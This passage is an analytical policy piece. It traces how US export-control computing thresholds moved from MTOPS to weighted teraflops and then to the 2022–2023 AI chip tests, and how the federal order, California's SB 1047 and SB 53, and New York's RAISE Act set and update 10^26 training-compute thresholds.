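The EU has so far left the AI Act's 10^25 threshold unchanged. The United States has repeatedly revised a comparable threshold in its export controls, which have long required companies to get a licence before selling sufficiently fast computers to certain countries. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the detailed rules. The AI Act's threshold applies to the total operations in a training run, whereas the US threshold applies to the operations a machine can perform each second. Presidents raised the US threshold seven times between 1993 and 2002, and in 2006 the government also replaced the unit.

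### Composite theoretical performance

From 1991 to 2006, US export controls measured computers in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. Exporters calculated a computer's score, called its composite theoretical performance (CTP), from its design, without timing it on real work. The score combined the machine's processors and counted arithmetic on short numbers as well as long ones. *Export Controls* (1999), a report by Congress's audit agency, GAO, gives a score of 1,283 MTOPS for one 550 MHz Intel Xeon chip and 8,983 for a computer with eight of them.

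*High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) traces the threshold from 195 MTOPS to 190,000. From 1996 it varied by country. The table gives the threshold for civilian buyers in tier 3, a group that included China, Russia, India and Israel. Military buyers had a lower threshold until August 2000.

| Change | Threshold (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
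| January 1996 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

Ordinary computers kept reaching the threshold because each generation of processors was faster and manufacturers put more of them in one machine. In 1999 a single Motorola G4 chip scored 2,469 MTOPS, above the military threshold of 2,000, and an eight-chip Xeon computer exceeded the civilian threshold of 7,000. By 2004 most new desktop computers scored between 6,000 and 12,000. Under the 1996 thresholds, many of them would have needed a licence for sale to an office in Moscow.

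Officials therefore set each new threshold just above the speed of a machine that the industry expected to sell soon. The 12,300 threshold was slightly above the 12,251 that Intel forecast for an eight-chip Pentium III computer. In August 2000, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2000), officials expected eight-chip machines of 26,000 MTOPS within months and set the threshold at 28,000.

The forecasts were not always right. The 190,000 figure matched servers with 32 Intel Itanium chips. The President's report to Congress said ten companies would make these servers widely available in early 2002, but GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) found that only one of the ten, Unisys, was making such a server in May 2002. Demand was also small. In 2001, exporters applied for only 16 licences for computers of 85,000 MTOPS or more, and the Commerce Department approved all but one.

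This method based the threshold on which computers were on sale, not on what a foreign army could do with them. Defense officials told GAO this, and computers at or below 190,000 MTOPS could meet 98% of their own department's military computing needs. The State Department replied that fast computers could no longer be controlled because buyers could link slower ones into a cluster. GAO had made a similar point in 2000, when the threshold was 28,000 MTOPS and clusters built from uncontrolled parts reached 70,000. But clusters were hard to run without a vendor's software, so a threshold below 190,000 might still have slowed some buyers.

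### Why the unit had to change

Raising the threshold could not correct a unit, composite theoretical performance (CTP), that ranked computers in the wrong order. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) describes the main fault, which was that CTP counted arithmetic on short numbers. By then, cheap processors could do large amounts of this arithmetic, mainly for sound and video, so CTP overstated their value for scientific calculation by up to a factor of two.

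CTP also understated vector supercomputers, whose processors apply one instruction to a row of numbers at once. These machines mattered more to weapons designers than collections of ordinary chips with the same score. A threshold high enough to exempt ordinary machines would therefore exempt some vector machines. The calculation had also become so complicated that exporters sometimes needed a manufacturer's confidential design data, and experts still disagreed on the result.

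### Adjusted peak performance

The replacement, adjusted peak performance (APP), counts only additions and multiplications on numbers at least 64 bits long. Its unit is the weighted teraflop (WT), a trillion such operations per second after weighting:

APP = W₁R₁ + W₂R₂ + … + WₙRₙ

R is a processor's peak rate in trillions of operations per second, and W is its weight, which is 0.9 for a vector processor and 0.3 for any other. The exporter finds R by multiplying the clock speed in gigahertz by the number of 64-bit results per cycle and dividing by 1,000. The new threshold for tier 3 was 0.75 WT.

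The 32-chip Itanium server shows how much the change mattered. It scored about 190,000 MTOPS, which put it at the old threshold. The first Itanium chips ran at up to 0.8 GHz and produced four results per cycle, so the new score is:

0.3 × (0.8 × 4 / 1,000) × 32 ≈ 0.031 WT

That is about 4% of 0.75 WT. For this kind of machine, the new unit came with a threshold roughly 24 times higher.

The next table uses examples from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006).

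| Machine | Processors | APP (WT) | Above 0.75 WT? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 Opteron servers linked by Ethernet | 4,096 | 0.006 | No |
| Cray XT3, with Opterons of the same speed | 4,096 | 6.4 | Yes |
| Cray X1E vector computer, small | 16 | 0.26 | No |
| Cray X1E vector computer, large | 1,024 | 16.6 | Yes |

The first two machines have the same peak arithmetic speed, but one scores about a thousand times as much as the other. APP adds processors together only if they share memory or communicate through specially designed hardware. A cluster joined by a standard network such as Ethernet scores the same as its fastest server, however many servers it has. BIS had treated clusters much the same way under CTP.

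The new formula therefore did not close the gap that GAO had identified in 2000. BIS accepted that it could not control clusters, and chose 0.75 WT partly because Chinese clusters already offered comparable computing power. The controls then focused on machines that a buyer could not easily assemble from parts. That was a reasonable use of a licensing system, although a patient buyer could still get a lot of computing power without a licence.

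BIS converted some minor thresholds more mechanically. It looked for a chip whose CTP score was close to the old number, calculated its APP and rounded up. The Intel 386, at about 6 MTOPS, gave a new figure of 0.00001 WT. This method is meant to keep coverage steady, much as Seveso's negotiators did for light gases when their unit changed.

The main threshold had no such aim. GAO's *Export Controls and High Performance Computers* (2006) examined 29 computers that the Commerce Department had licensed, with extensive conditions, since the 2002 increase. Under the new threshold, 28 of them would no longer have needed a licence. The Commerce and Defense Departments said they had compared data from government, industry, universities and intelligence sources, but officials had not documented the steps, so GAO could not establish why they had picked 0.75 over other figures.

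### Who had to agree to the 2006 change

The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate controls on arms and goods with military uses, agrees on common thresholds by consensus, but each member decides on its own licences. In 2002 the United States raised its threshold to 190,000 MTOPS without the group's agreement, while other members stayed at 28,000. This gave American companies an advantage over foreign competitors, but State Department officials feared that later agreements would be harder to reach. The United States and Japan sought the group's agreement on the new unit before adopting it.

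A 1997 law required the President to send Congress a report before raising the threshold for tier 3, but did not give Congress a vote on the increase. The report had to cover foreign availability, possible military uses and the effect on national security. An increase in the threshold for advance notification could take effect only six months after the report, a delay that Congress cut to 60 days in October 2000. GAO found the reports inadequate in 1999, 2000, 2002 and 2006, but the increases went ahead. The August 2000 report covered only 22 of 172 known military uses.

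That law referred to composite theoretical performance by name, so the Commerce Secretary told GAO in 2002 that Congress would have to amend it before the government could replace the unit. In 2006, the President instead introduced the new unit in the same kind of report that had accompanied earlier increases.

| Step towards the new unit | Date |
|---|---|
| Study for the Commerce and Defense Departments calls MTOPS a poor measure | 1995 |
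| GAO recommends an expert panel on alternatives | December 2000 |
| Commerce convenes the panel | 2004 |
| United States proposes 0.75 WT to Wassenaar | April 2005 |
| Wassenaar members agree | December 2005 |
| President reports to Congress | 3 February 2006 |
| BIS rule takes effect | 24 April 2006 |

Officials could raise the threshold within months, but replacing the unit it was measured in took more than a decade from the 1995 study. During that time they kept raising the threshold, though many of them no longer trusted the unit.

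The rule took effect on the day BIS published it. Exporters had some warning, since Wassenaar had agreed on the change four months earlier, and most of them benefited from the change. BIS then issued two more rules to correct mistakes, *Corrections to Rule that Implemented the New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2007) in March and *Additional Corrections to the Rule That Implemented the New Formula* (2007) in June. Earlier threshold increases had also left errors, such as a figure of 500 MTOPS in a section on licence processing, which officials had overlooked each time they raised the threshold.

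Both units remain in use. Intel publishes MTOPS scores for customers in countries that still require them, and AMD (2026) lists the performance of its server processors in weighted teraflops.

### The October 2022 test for AI chips

APP was a poor measure of AI chips because developers train models mostly with numbers of 16 bits or fewer. A processor that cannot do 64-bit arithmetic has an APP of zero, however fast it is. BIS now wanted to measure the short-number arithmetic that it had excluded in 2006 as a distraction.

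In October 2022 BIS introduced a separate test for individual chips. A chip needed a licence for export to China if it met both of these conditions:

- trillions of operations per second × length of the numbers in bits ≥ 4,800
- rate of data transfer to and from other chips ≥ 600 gigabytes per second.

Multiplying by the number's length makes a 16-bit operation count twice as much as an 8-bit one. The transfer rate matters because a large training run uses thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. According to ArentFox's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022), BIS would refuse licences by default, except for some buyers in China with American headquarters. Less powerful chips, from 8 trillion operations or 150 gigabytes per second according to Berkeley Lab's *U.S. Drops New Export Controls*, went into a lower category with much lighter controls.

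Nvidia's A100 chip performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so it scores 312 × 16 = 4,992. With that score and a data transfer rate of 600 gigabytes per second, it met both conditions. For the Chinese market, Nvidia made the A800, which had the same arithmetic speed but a transfer rate of 400 gigabytes per second. The A800 did not meet the second condition, so the new licence requirement did not apply to it.

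### The October 2023 test

A year later BIS dropped the transfer rate and used two other measures:

total processing performance = trillions of operations per second × length in bits

performance density = total processing performance / chip area in mm²

Export Compliance Daily gives the new thresholds, which form two bands.

| Band | Total processing performance | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
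| Upper | 4,800 or more | Any |
| Upper | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Lower | 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 |
| Lower | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 |

A chip that fits any row is covered. The A800 had not changed and still scored 4,992, but that score now put it in the upper band. BIS explained that chips below the 2022 thresholds had still been useful for training. The earlier test had been easy to design around because it covered only chips that met both conditions, so Nvidia needed to slow down only the connections.

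Performance density deals with another way around the rules, which is to buy many smaller chips in place of a few large ones. Suppose that three chips each have a total processing performance of 2,000:

| Chip area (mm²) | Performance density | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 6.7 | Upper band |
| 500 | 4.0 | Lower band |
| 700 | 2.9 | Not covered |

To stay outside both bands, a designer has to spread the same computing power over more silicon, which makes the chip more expensive.

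The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) also extended the licence requirement for these chips beyond China and Macau to several other groups of countries. For many of the added destinations, the bureau would presume approval unless the buyer or its parent company had its headquarters in Macau or in a country under an arms embargo, such as China. A chip above the threshold under both tests could therefore need a licence for a destination that had not required one before.

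Nvidia responded with the H20, which had a total processing performance of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9, just below the lower band's thresholds of 2,400 and 3.2. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence anyway, without first amending the published thresholds. In January 2026 BIS relaxed its policy on more powerful chips. They still needed a licence for China, but if a chip's total processing performance was below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, BIS would consider applications case by case rather than presume refusal. Neither of the earlier tests had used memory bandwidth.

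### How much notice exporters had

BIS issued both chip tests as interim final rules, which take effect before the agency has considered public comments on them. Unlike in 2006, it did not wait for Wassenaar to agree. The table compares how long exporters had to prepare once each rule was public.

| Change | Made public | In force | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increase to 190,000 MTOPS | 2 January 2002 | 5 March 2002 | 62 |
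| Switch to weighted teraflops | 24 April 2006 | 24 April 2006 | 0 |
| First chip test | 7 October 2022 | 21 October 2022 | 14 |
| Second chip test | 25 October 2023 | 17 November 2023 | 23 |

The dates for the first chip test come from a briefing by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2022) and from ArentFox. For the second test, the delay in the table runs from official publication, while BIS describes it as 30 days.

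Exporters had much less notice of the two chip rules than of the 2002 increase, even though they needed the time more. A company can safely ignore a higher threshold for a while, but one that misses a stricter rule may ship a chip illegally. Several companies and trade groups asked BIS for longer delays and for consultation before publication. One complained that the 2022 rule was so complex that only a small group of specialists could fully understand it.

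BIS replied that six months' warning in 2022 would have let Chinese buyers stockpile parts for future supercomputers and acquire chipmaking equipment. This is a strong reason for speed. It does not apply to Seveso, where a reclassified site gets a year to notify the authorities and its operator gains little by buying more of the chemical in the meantime. But the risk of stockpiling does not justify every difficulty with the 2022 rule. BIS consulted its technical advisory committees beforehand, yet still expected unintended effects and relied on comments to find them. It received 43 sets of comments on the chip controls and related provisions, and simplified the calculation in 2023. The 2018 law on export controls allows BIS to impose new controls without first publishing a proposal, so exporters have no guarantee of more time at the next revision.

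## California, New York and the revoked federal order: other ways to update a compute threshold

The Commerce Department's export bureau rewrote its chip thresholds at a few weeks' notice, and the department briefly had a similar power over AI models. A presidential order of October 2023 set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations of training compute and required the Commerce Secretary to keep it up to date. California and New York later used the same number in their laws but did not give an agency the power to change it.

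| | Federal order | California's SB 1047 | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial compute threshold | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| Money test | None | Training cost above $100 million | Revenue above $500 million, for the stricter duties | Same as SB 53 |
| Who can change the compute threshold | Commerce Secretary | Government Operations Agency | Legislature | Legislature |
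| Timetable | Regular updates, no dates | By 1 January 2027, then yearly | Recommendations by 1 January 2027, then yearly | Recommendations yearly from 1 January 2028 |
| Status in December 2026 | Revoked | Vetoed | In force | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |

### The federal order of 2023

Executive Order 14110 required companies developing the most powerful models to report to the government their training plans, their protection of the finished model and their safety test results. It also required the Commerce Secretary to "define, and thereafter update as needed on a regular basis" the technical conditions for reporting (Federal Register, 2023). The Secretary had to consult other departments and the Director of National Intelligence, but did not need a vote in Congress.

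Until the Secretary acted, the interim thresholds were 10^26 operations for most models and 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. A model trained on gene sequences with 5 × 10^23 operations was therefore above its threshold, while a language model trained with a hundred times as many operations was below its own. The two state laws cover only general-purpose models, so they exclude specialised biological models of any size.

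President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, ending both thresholds after less than 15 months. This was a month before the release of Grok-3, the first model known to have crossed the general threshold, although companies planning such models already had to report.

In June 2026 a new order, 14409, created a category of "covered frontier models". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the order expands voluntary oversight but does not require licences, so developers do not have to submit covered models for approval.

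### SB 1047 and the limits of the agency's power

SB 1047 would have given the most control to an agency. From 2027, its compute test would have used "a threshold determined by the Government Operations Agency", according to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, a database copy of the bill. The bill would have required the agency to issue regulations by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, subject to approval, according to the summary in the California Legislature's *SB 1047*.

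The agency could not have changed the bill's second condition, a training cost above $100 million. Inside Global Tech explains that this figure rose with inflation and that developers had to calculate the cost from average market prices for cloud computing. Suppose that a rented chip performs 1.42 × 10^18 operations an hour, as the chips in the earlier EU example do. A model at the threshold then needs:

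10^26 / (1.42 × 10^18) ≈ 70 million chip-hours

| Rental price per chip-hour | Cost of 10^26 operations | Operations that $100 million buys |
|---|---|---|
| $2 | $140 million | 7.1 × 10^25 |
| $1 | $70 million | 1.4 × 10^26 |

At $2 an hour, the agency could have covered more models by lowering the compute threshold to 7.1 × 10^25, but lowering it further would not have affected models trained from scratch. At $1 an hour, the cost test would have excluded some models above 10^26, so falling prices would have loosened the law without anyone deciding to change it.

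Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by the think tank CSIS, quotes his veto message, in which he objected that focusing on the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security" and that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. The agency could have done little about this, because the cost test would have excluded cheap models at any compute threshold.

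### SB 53

A year later Newsom signed a lighter law, SB 53, most of which has applied since 1 January 2026, according to the National Law Review. Anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations is a "frontier developer" and must publish basic information about each new model and report serious safety incidents. A frontier developer that, with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year is a "large frontier developer" and must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The law's civil penalties, up to $1 million per violation, apply only to large frontier developers.

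The legislature kept control of all these definitions. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the state's Department of Technology must "make recommendations about whether and how to update" them. The first report to the legislature is due by 1 January 2027, but legislators are not required to act on it.

The department must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can check the result. It must also follow any federal definition that fits the law's purposes. These criteria favour a new compute figure over a test of capability.

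SB 53 also sets out how to count compute, which the EU leaves mostly to guidelines. The total must include the original training run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes. The rule does not mention synthetic data. A developer that uses 9 × 10^25 operations for training and 1.6 × 10^25 to generate private training data would exceed 10^26 under the EU's method but could argue that it is below California's threshold. The law does not direct any agency to issue guidelines on this.

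Legislators knew that the threshold could miss dangerous models. They wrote in the law's findings that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in future and that further legislation may then be necessary. An earlier draft required the Attorney General to send the legislature a proposal if that happened. CSIS compares this to the European Commission's power to designate models, but the Attorney General could only have proposed a change, and legislators removed the requirement from the final law.

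The threshold of 10^26 operations already misses some models with known security weaknesses. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that DeepSeek's latest models fell below it, although US government tests had found them far easier to hijack than comparable American models.

### The RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it. She signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The original tests in the table come from MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* and JD Supra.

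| Test | As first signed | As amended |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million in compute costs | More than 10^26 operations |
| Distilled model | More than $5 million in compute costs | No separate test |
| Large developer | More than $100 million spent in total on compute for frontier models | More than $500 million in revenue in the previous year |

The RAISE Act's new revenue test removes some companies from the class of large developers and adds others, though Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes it as narrowing the class. A start-up that has spent $300 million on computing and earns $200 million a year leaves the class, while a company with $2 billion in revenue that trained its only frontier model for $70 million enters it. Neither had any duties yet, because the law takes effect on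 1 January 2027.

From 2028, a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services must report each year to the governor and legislative leaders. Under the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the report must include "recommended updates to this article, if any", but there is no list of criteria for them like California's. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) notes that the office can also make rules. However, the 10^26 and $500 million figures are in the statute itself, so changing either appears to require a new law.

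Large developers also pay for the office in proportional shares. If four paid equally and an amendment exempted one, each of the other three would pay a third more.

Illinois has since enacted a third law, SB 315, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with the other two. Maldonado's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* reports that SB 315 uses California's threshold. If California alone raised its threshold to 10^27, a developer with a model at 5 × 10^26 would still be covered in New York and Illinois, so the change would do little to reduce its obligations unless the other legislatures followed.

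### How a revenue test changes the effect of compute growth

When a law sets its threshold by compute alone, every company whose models grow past it must meet the full duties. Adding a revenue test can delay this by years. The hypothetical developer in the next table increases its training compute 4.5-fold a year, about the rate of the leading models, and doubles its revenue each year.

| Year | Largest model (operations) | Revenue in the previous year | Status under SB 53 |
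|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 4 × 10^25 | $75 million | Not covered |
| 2027 | 1.8 × 10^26 | $150 million | Frontier developer |
| 2028 | 8.1 × 10^26 | $300 million | Frontier developer |
| 2029 | 3.6 × 10^27 | $600 million | Large frontier developer |

The developer crosses the compute threshold in 2027 but does not need a risk plan until 2029, when its largest model uses 20 times as much compute. If its revenue stayed at $300 million, it would never need one. It would become a large developer immediately if a company with $1 billion in revenue bought it in 2027, because affiliates' revenue counts.

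The revenue test therefore limits how much the stricter tier can grow as compute increases. Forecasts of dozens of models above 10^26 matter less when the main duties fall on a few high-revenue companies, though those companies must still report on every new frontier model. The test also weakens the argument that the compute threshold should be raised to protect small firms, an argument behind much of the pressure on the EU.

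Revenue, however, measures a company's ability to pay for compliance, not the danger of its models. A laboratory with billions of dollars from investors but nothing yet on sale could train the world's most capable model without entering the stricter tier. The $500 million figure is also fixed, so inflation will gradually bring in companies that are smaller in real terms.

### Federal pre-emption

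Congress could override all three state laws, but by late November 2026 it had not done so. In June, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported on a House draft. In July, representatives from both parties introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would set national standards with duties that vary by developer size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

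House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). A Senate draft would override state laws and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). On 29 November the technology industry was still campaigning for a single national rulebook (Broadband Breakfast, 2026, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*).

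Pre-emption might not change the threshold at first, since Maldonado notes that the Great American AI Act, a draft House bill, also uses 10^26. But if Congress suspended the state thresholds for three years and they then returned unchanged, they could be badly out of date, because at recent rates the leading models' compute would have grown about 90-fold.

### Legislative or agency control

The European Parliament argued for legislative control of Seveso because elected members should answer for a law's scope, and the same argument applies here. A bill also gives companies public warning of a change. The federal order had neither advantage, because one president created its thresholds by signature and the next removed them the same way. But this is a weakness of executive orders more than of agencies. SB 1047 would have put the agency's power in a statute, which only the legislature could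 have repealed.

New York acted quickly, replacing its tests about three months after the first signing, but the governor and lawmakers had already agreed to make changes, and they were copying California rather than responding to new technology. SB 53 is a better guide to normal speed, since it was introduced in January 2025 and took effect a year later. On the same timetable, a bill based on California's first recommendations would change the threshold in January 2028, by which time the leading models' compute would have grown another 4.5-fold.

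An agency could act sooner and might also know more. LawAI, which advises on AI law, told California's expert working group that laws should name a capable body to update definitions and give it the information and expertise it needs. In California, developers send incident reports and summaries of internal risks to the Office of Emergency Services, which must restrict access to the summaries, but the Department of Technology writes the recommendations. New York gives both jobs to one office, so that office's advice may be better informed, though the advice starts a year later.

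Maldonado wants Congress to go further and direct the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation to write a definition based on capabilities and update it regularly. However, developers could not be sure before training a model whether the definition would apply to it.

Leaving the compute threshold to legislators does little harm when it is too low, because the revenue test already exempts small companies from the heaviest duties. Waiting for legislation is more serious when an efficient model trained with less than 10^26 operations turns out to be dangerous. The European Commission can designate such a model individually, but California would have to pass a law and might also have to change its revenue test.
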